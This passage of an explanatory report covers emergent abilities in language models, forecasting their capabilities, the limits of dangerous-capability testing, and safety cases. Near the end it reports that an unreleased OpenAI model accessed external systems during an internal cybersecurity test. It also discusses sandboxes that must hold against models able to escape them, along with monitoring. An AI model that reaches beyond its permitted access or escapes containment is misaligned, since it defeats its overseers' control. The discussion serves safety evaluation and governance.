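Scoring rules don't explain every case, because some changes remain abrupt even when researchers measure them continuously. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. They call the skills "quanta", after the packets in which Max Planck supposed that energy comes. Models learn the most often useful skills first. If the *k*-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), then the loss of a model that has learned *n* skills is:

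$$L_n \approx L_{\infty} + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L*∞ is the lowest possible loss and *C* is a constant. The model learns each skill suddenly, but each skill affects only a small share of the text, so the total loss falls smoothly. For Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. They assume that a model with twice as many parameters learns twice as many skills, in which case doubling a model's size would reduce the remaining loss by only about 6%.

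To check that this could work, they built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each one, a network had to discover which 3 of 100 binary digits mattered and report whether their sum was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, at different times, while the average loss fell smoothly.

In real language models, some predictions improved sharply at one model size, but most improved at several. This would happen if most predictions depended on many skills, but also if learning were gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Later work gives this assumption mixed support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites researchers who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. *Physics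 of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training.

If the theory is roughly right, whether AGI seems to arrive gradually will depend partly on how it is defined. An average over many tasks, such as GDPval's win rate, would rise fairly smoothly as models gained one skill after another. A definition that requires a system to reach the human median on every one of ten faculties could be met suddenly, when a model gained the last missing skill.

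### Skills that only work together

A task that needs several skills can suddenly become possible even if a model gains the skills one at a time. Michaud and colleagues mention a theory by Arora and Goyal in which predicting text requires combinations of skills. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. Doubling a model's skills from 10 to 20 increases the number of possible sets of four from 210 to 4,845, about 23 times as many. Most of those sets are probably useless, but the number of useful ones could grow just as quickly.

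Partial credit may not reveal this kind of progress. If a job requires arithmetic, programming, tax law and the ability to read a table, a model with only three of the four may produce nothing of value. A tester would have to know which skills the job needs and examine each one separately. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* provides some evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

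### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models on varying amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same test scores, whether they were small and trained on more text or large and trained on less. This helps explain why newer small models often beat older large ones at supposedly emergent tasks.

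Scores rose steadily as loss fell on eight of the 12 tests. The other four were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese. Models did no better than guessing on these until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold in the exam results when they measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, which can change gradually. This seems to conflict with a result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who had made some of LaMDA's jumps disappear by using the Brier score. That score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. But Du and colleagues point out that it can improve even if the model gets no better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. One that picks an option at random, gives it 70% and splits the rest equally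 scores 1.02 on average. If the second model became less confident, its score would improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75, even though it would still be guessing.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so developers can't use it for other models. It also describes where the improvement starts but doesn't explain why. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

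### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear abruptly within a single training run, while the model's size stays the same. The best-known case is called grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the original experiments by Power and colleagues, in which small networks memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. This improvement could not be predicted from their training loss, which had been close to zero for a long time.

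Researchers have not settled on a cause. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists four explanations of grokking and notes that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt can appear during training and later fade. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will keep every ability it gains.

Language models usually don't memorise their whole training text first, so grokking may be a poor guide to them. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a more specific mechanism. They studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs per size, each with a different random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very small for much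 of the run, then jumped between consecutive saved versions of the model. These versions were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to use. The heads at first spread their attention almost evenly, but then some began to select the previous token and others the token to copy. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the version of the model from just before the jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could.

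An artificial task helps to explain why such patterns are hard to learn gradually. A network received 16 binary digits and had to report whether the sum of three particular digits was odd or even. Finding two of the three is no better than guessing, because the third can always reverse the answer, so the network gets almost no sign of progress until it has found them all. In training, loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. When Baherwani and colleagues steered the network's attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once. A more generous scoring rule would not remove the all-or-nothing element in this task, because it is part of the problem itself.

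### Luck

Larger Pythia models learned to continue the sequence earlier on average, but the timing varied widely, and some of the smaller ones never did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such differences between models of the same size explain many of the jumps that people attribute to size. Researchers usually miss these differences because they train only one model of each size.

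Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that succeeded and one that failed. As size increased, more models succeeded. The average score rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score jumped.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a developer. Suppose a run that learns a skill scores 80% and one that doesn't scores 0:

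| Relative model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

One in ten of the smallest models would have the ability, but a developer that trained only one model of each size would most likely get scores of 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and wrongly conclude that the ability requires a model of size 4.

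These results count against both sides of the earlier debate. The two groups were still visible in the loss, so the scoring rule had not created them. But models can learn the skill at sizes smaller than the one at which most runs succeed.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the final layer of a 500-million-parameter model 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, some of the models scored close to zero because they could not follow the multiple-choice format, while the rest scored about 25% (the level of guessing) or more. A model three times as large reached that level every time. This result is mostly about learning a format, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times. But if luck also matters for frontier models, a developer might test a model for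 a dangerous ability, not find it, and then get that ability by repeating the training run.

### Sudden gains from reinforcement learning

Most of this research is about models learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a model only for a perfect solution, so the training signal itself is all-or-nothing. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles in a programming language they invented, based on an old game. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

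Training that rewarded only perfect solutions failed because the model never produced one. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each check that a program passed. After they switched to rewarding only perfect solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

Feedback probably accounts for much of this pattern, because each improvement gives the model more successes to learn from, which speeds up the next improvement. Training compares 16 attempts at the same puzzle, and the model learns only when some attempts do better than others. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of these groups of 16 contain a success. At a 1% success rate, 15% of them do, and at 10%, 81% do. These figures assume that all the puzzles are equally difficult, but the feedback would occur even if difficulty varied.

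Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only sharpens abilities a model already has. The 128 failed attempts are good evidence against that view in this case, although the model was small and the type of puzzle was narrow. In separate tests with simulations of bouncing balls, training helped with harder problems and new combinations, but the models mostly failed when a problem needed a different approach.

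The model had 4 billion parameters throughout, so a safety rule based on size would have missed the change. A test at step 400 would also have missed it, because the model almost always failed at that point. Developers who rely on reinforcement learning have reason to test for dangerous abilities during training as well as before and after it.

### Is "emergence" the right word?

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think that AI researchers misuse the term "emergence". In physics, a property is emergent when it allows a simpler description of the whole system. For example, engineers can use quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without tracking each molecule. Emergence need not be sudden. In Anderson's example, molecules flip less and less often as they get heavier. Krakauer and colleagues would not call it emergence if a program started to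 work only when somebody added the last line.

They also doubt the comparison with phase transitions, such as water freezing. Water freezes as one simple quantity, its temperature, changes, whereas the scale of a language model includes a large amount of human writing, which already contains much of the knowledge the model later displays. Before calling an ability emergent, they would want evidence that the network had reorganised itself around a simpler internal representation that explains the new behaviour.

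This dispute is partly about vocabulary. A company that discovers an unexpected hacking ability in its model has the same problem whatever anyone calls it. But a test score alone can't show whether a network has reorganised or memorised similar questions, so it is reasonable to ask for internal evidence. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found provide some of that evidence. A few understandable patterns predict when an ability appears and can make it appear early. So far this works for simple skills in very small models.

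Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent abilities from emergent intelligence, by which they mean solving many different problems with a few compact ideas. They suspect that language models are closer to an enormous collection of calculators than to a mathematician. This would matter under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires efficient learning, but not under a definition that lists tasks, since a large enough collection could complete them. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against the calculator view.

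## How much can a developer know about a model before training it?

Before training a model, developers can predict its loss well if they keep the training method the same. They can also predict some test scores, mostly on tests where smaller models already have a little success. They have no method for predicting everything people will be able to do with the model, which is what they would most need to know to decide whether training it is safe.

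### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict both loss and test scores for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers forecast the final loss shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. They measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training text, and fitted this curve to smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

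*C* is training compute, and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant *b* is negative, so loss falls as compute rises. GPT-4's loss was very close to the forecast, even though the smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

The researchers also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

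This method extrapolates the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero, so it works only if every smaller model solves each problem at least once in many attempts. A developer can use it to predict how fast an existing ability will improve, but not when a new one will appear.

OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example. Models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, even if it had turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better.

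Pachocki made a much vaguer forecast in November 2026, when he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding progress in AI. His figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, but a developer can't tell from that figure whether to prepare for better medicines or better cyberattacks.

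### How often do test scores follow a trend?

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss tend to get similar test scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that this holds even for models of different designs, as long as the training data stay the same. If scores also followed a simple curve as loss fell, a developer could forecast the loss and use it to predict the score.

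Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable trend in scores in only 18 (39%). In the other 28, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, varied too much to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

Small changes to an experiment could create or remove a trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models all had similar losses, while a study with a wider range of models showed the trend more clearly.

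The apparent relationship between loss and test performance also depends on which text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups of models, each trained on a different large collection of text. When they measured loss on web text, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they used computer code instead, one group appeared to do much better than the other at the same loss. On another test, switching from web text to code reversed which group looked better.

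*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a further problem with forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that a model will give the right option a probability of 35%. The model answers correctly if the three wrong options share the rest equally, at about 22% each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 40%. The developer would therefore have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

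The 39% figure comes from models much smaller than current ones, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might make more tests predictable, so it isn't a general success rate for forecasts. But it means a developer should check whether a test has followed a trend before relying on a forecast for it.

### Using other people's models

A developer usually has only a few models trained in the same way, which makes it hard to tell a sudden jump from a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by combining the scores of about 100 public models from many developers on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly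 80% by itself.

They then used those factors to predict scores on harder tasks. In simplified form, with a single factor *S*, their model is:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta S + \alpha, \qquad S \approx \theta \ln C + \nu$$

Here *p* is the score on the harder task, as a fraction, and *C* is training compute. The constants *θ* and *ν* differ between families of models, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. The other two, *β* and *α*, depend on the task.

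This equation produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises the left side by 2. If one model scores 2%, the next three, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, would score 13%, 53% and 89%. Someone who tested only the first and third models would see a jump from 2% to 53%, although the curve is smooth.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions worked well on four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They published their forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts proved accurate, which is better evidence than a good fit to results already known.

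However, the method needs a model's scores on the standard tests. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, for example, but they used its scores on simpler tests, which nobody could have measured until OpenAI had trained it. To make the same forecast before training, a developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, using its own earlier models. A new training method could change the relationship between compute and scores.

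### Fine-tuning a small model to foresee a jump

None of this helps much if every existing model scores no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means briefly training them further on examples of one task. A model that can't do a task from only a few examples in its instructions can sometimes do it after fine-tuning, and with more training examples, weaker models can do it too.

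Snell and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples. For each number, they found the loss at which scores began to rise above chance. They then fitted a curve to these points and extended it back to the handful of examples that would fit in a model's instructions. They used this to forecast the loss at which a model could do the task without fine-tuning.

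They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability, and counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the correct loss. The table shows how much more compute the first capable model needed than the best model used in the forecast. The last column converts this into time, assuming the effective compute in the largest training runs grows tenfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective computing power as a whole.

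| Test | Compute gap | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 4.3 times | 8 months |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | 7 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 3 months |

Several months' warning would be useful, but Snell and colleagues say the results fall "far short" of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast for HumanEval, which would be equivalent to about three years' warning. OpenAI's task was easier, though, because its smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

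Snell and colleagues also tried the method on difficult programming problems that Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. The researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against.

Fine-tuning also requires somebody to choose the task and supply correct answers, often several hundred. For a dangerous ability, this would mean deliberately training a model to have it. The method may also work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and developers can't use it to anticipate an ability that nobody has thought to test.

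### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because most scores end up close to 100%. Developers then switch to harder tests, which makes long-term trends difficult to follow. Ho and colleagues addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by putting models and tests on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(A - D)}}$$

*A* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *s* controls how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Researchers can compare two models that never took the same test if other models took both tests, much as people can use chess ratings to compare players who have never played each other.

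For example, suppose *s* is 1 and two models have abilities of 3 and 5. On a test of difficulty 0, they score 95% and 99%, so they look almost equally good. On a test of difficulty 5, they score 12% and 50%. The common scale makes it possible to combine both results, but someone still has to write the harder test.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can extend the index's trend, but that trend has already changed once. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, published by Epoch AI, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had in the previous two years. A forecast from the old trend would have missed almost half of the later improvement. The group's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures and attributed the speed-up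 to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step.

Loss has also departed from its trend over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's researchers analysed figures Pachocki published. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data for a particular method, not to the date. But outsiders usually don't know how much compute a developer will use or how its method has changed, so they often have to predict loss from the date.

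### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared it with earlier models by combining about 15 cybersecurity tests on one scale. Most of the tests measured the ability to exploit software flaws, for example to take control of a program. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released around the same time, was about three months ahead.

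Some of the largest gains came in tasks with many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on separate hacking challenges but a significant improvement on simulated attacks that required a sequence of actions. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

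These results are evidence against forecasts based on dates, but they don't prove that Anthropic was surprised. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos was not a break from the trend after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models, though he considers that ability effectively a break in its own right. If he is correct, someone who knew the model's size might have expected much of the improvement. Defenders outside Anthropic had to prepare for the model without knowing its size.

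It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. One company claimed that small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

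Existing tests couldn't measure this ability well, because models already scored close to the maximum on them. Two months after the announcement, outsiders still couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the extra searching. A forecast made before training would have been even less certain.

### A test can only set a lower limit

Testers who see a model break into a test network know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts they gave it. A developer can claim an achievement after one success, but to claim that a model is safe, it needs an upper limit on what the model could do for anyone, under any conditions.

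Even repeated failures on a test are weak statistical evidence that a model can't carry out an attack. A model that fails all 10 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, because a model with that rate would fail 10 times in a row 5% of the time. Testers would need about 300 consecutive failures to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1%. A rate much lower than 1% might still be enough for an attacker who could try thousands of times.

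More attempts can't correct for a poor testing method. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, the same small models scored no better than chance when prompted but much better after fine-tuning. Testers who had only prompted them would have concluded that they lacked the ability. This matters most for models whose parameters are public, because anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune them.

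Testing the wrong version of a model can also hide its abilities. Some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview and found it about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the later version, which Anthropic gave to outside organisations, was much stronger. Even people who tested the later version could miss the difference if both models scored close to the maximum on their tests.

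### Abilities that arrive after the forecast

A forecast of loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses any gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. In his reply to OpenAI, Kaplan illustrated the difference with AECI, Anthropic's index of scores on many benchmarks. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models differed even more:

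| Model | Loss after pretraining | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason before answering. The later model, o3, scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. A developer who had perfectly forecast the losses, but knew nothing else, would have wrongly expected GPT-4o, o1 and o3 to be about equally capable and GPT-4.5 to be the best of the four.

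People can also make a model more useful after training ends. They can give it better tools, as with the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by more than 35 percentage points, or write better instructions. They can also pay for more attempts and keep the best result, which works especially well when software can check whether an attempt succeeded, as it often can in hacking. A developer that tests a model once before release may therefore underestimate what people will do with it a year later.

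### Training in stages

Developers can partly make up for poor forecasts by increasing a model's training in steps and testing it after each one. They then need to predict only the next step, where existing methods work best. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy called for dangerous-capability tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Going from a thousandth of the planned compute to the full amount would take five such steps.

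A fourfold step is close to the limit of what fine-tuning could predict in Snell and colleagues' experiments. They could predict that far ahead on MMLU and almost that far on GSM8K, but only about half as far on the other two tests. A developer could find no sign of an ability like the ones those two tests measure in one round of testing, and have a model with that ability before the next round.

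Developers can save versions of a single model during training and test those, rather than train a separate model for each stage. This adds little to the cost. But an unfinished model has usually had no reinforcement learning, so the tests may miss abilities that appear later. Testers can reduce this problem by fine-tuning each saved version before testing it. They also need to test during reinforcement learning, since abilities can appear abruptly there too.

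The tests can be dangerous too, so a developer that relies on testing between stages has to contain the model before knowing what it can do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards.

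### Safety margins

A developer can also act before a model reaches a dangerous level by setting a warning threshold below it. Engineers use a similar safety margin for aircraft wings, which must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. They can calculate that load and then pull on a real wing until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable way to find the greatest ability that people could draw out of a model, so choosing a margin is much harder for them.

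Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, which was larger than the fourfold gap between tests. This might not be enough. Suppose a model just passes its safety test, and the developer then trains it with almost four times as much compute before testing it again. If better tools and instructions later help as much as a fivefold increase in compute, the total effect is equivalent to almost 20 times as much compute as at the last test. A sixfold margin would cover the extra training alone, but not both together.

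A larger margin would cause more false alarms. The developer might delay a harmless and useful model, or spend money on safeguards before they are needed. These mistakes are easier to justify when the risk is a weapon that could kill millions of people than when it is convincing spam. The margin should also be larger for abilities that appear abruptly, but developers often can't tell in advance which abilities will.

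### Safety cases

OpenAI now wants to combine this kind of evidence in safety cases, which its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

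In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that could support such arguments, with different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a program can reach. When its staff use a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and closely monitors its behaviour. After release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment.

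A developer who uses a sandbox can try to show that the model couldn't cause serious harm from inside it even if the model had dangerous abilities, rather than that the model lacks those abilities. This approach is more promising because the developer can inspect the sandbox before training starts. But the argument still assumes something about the model's abilities, since the sandbox has to hold against a model that may be better at escaping than any earlier one.

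Containment is also less useful after release, because customers want a model that can use the internet and run programs. The developer then has to rely on monitoring and misuse filters, or on evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Such evidence would have to set an upper limit on what the model can do, which tests can't provide. A developer might therefore have a fairly strong safety case for training a model but a weak one for releasing it.

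Forecasts could make both kinds of safety case more convincing. Before each stage of training, a developer could write down the range of results it expected on each important test, give the forecast to an outside assessor, and agree to stop if the model scored above the range. An unexpectedly good score would be a reason to pause even if it was below the danger level, because it would mean the developer's understanding of the model was wrong. OpenAI has already shown that part of this is practical by registering its HumanEval forecasts before it finished training GPT-4.
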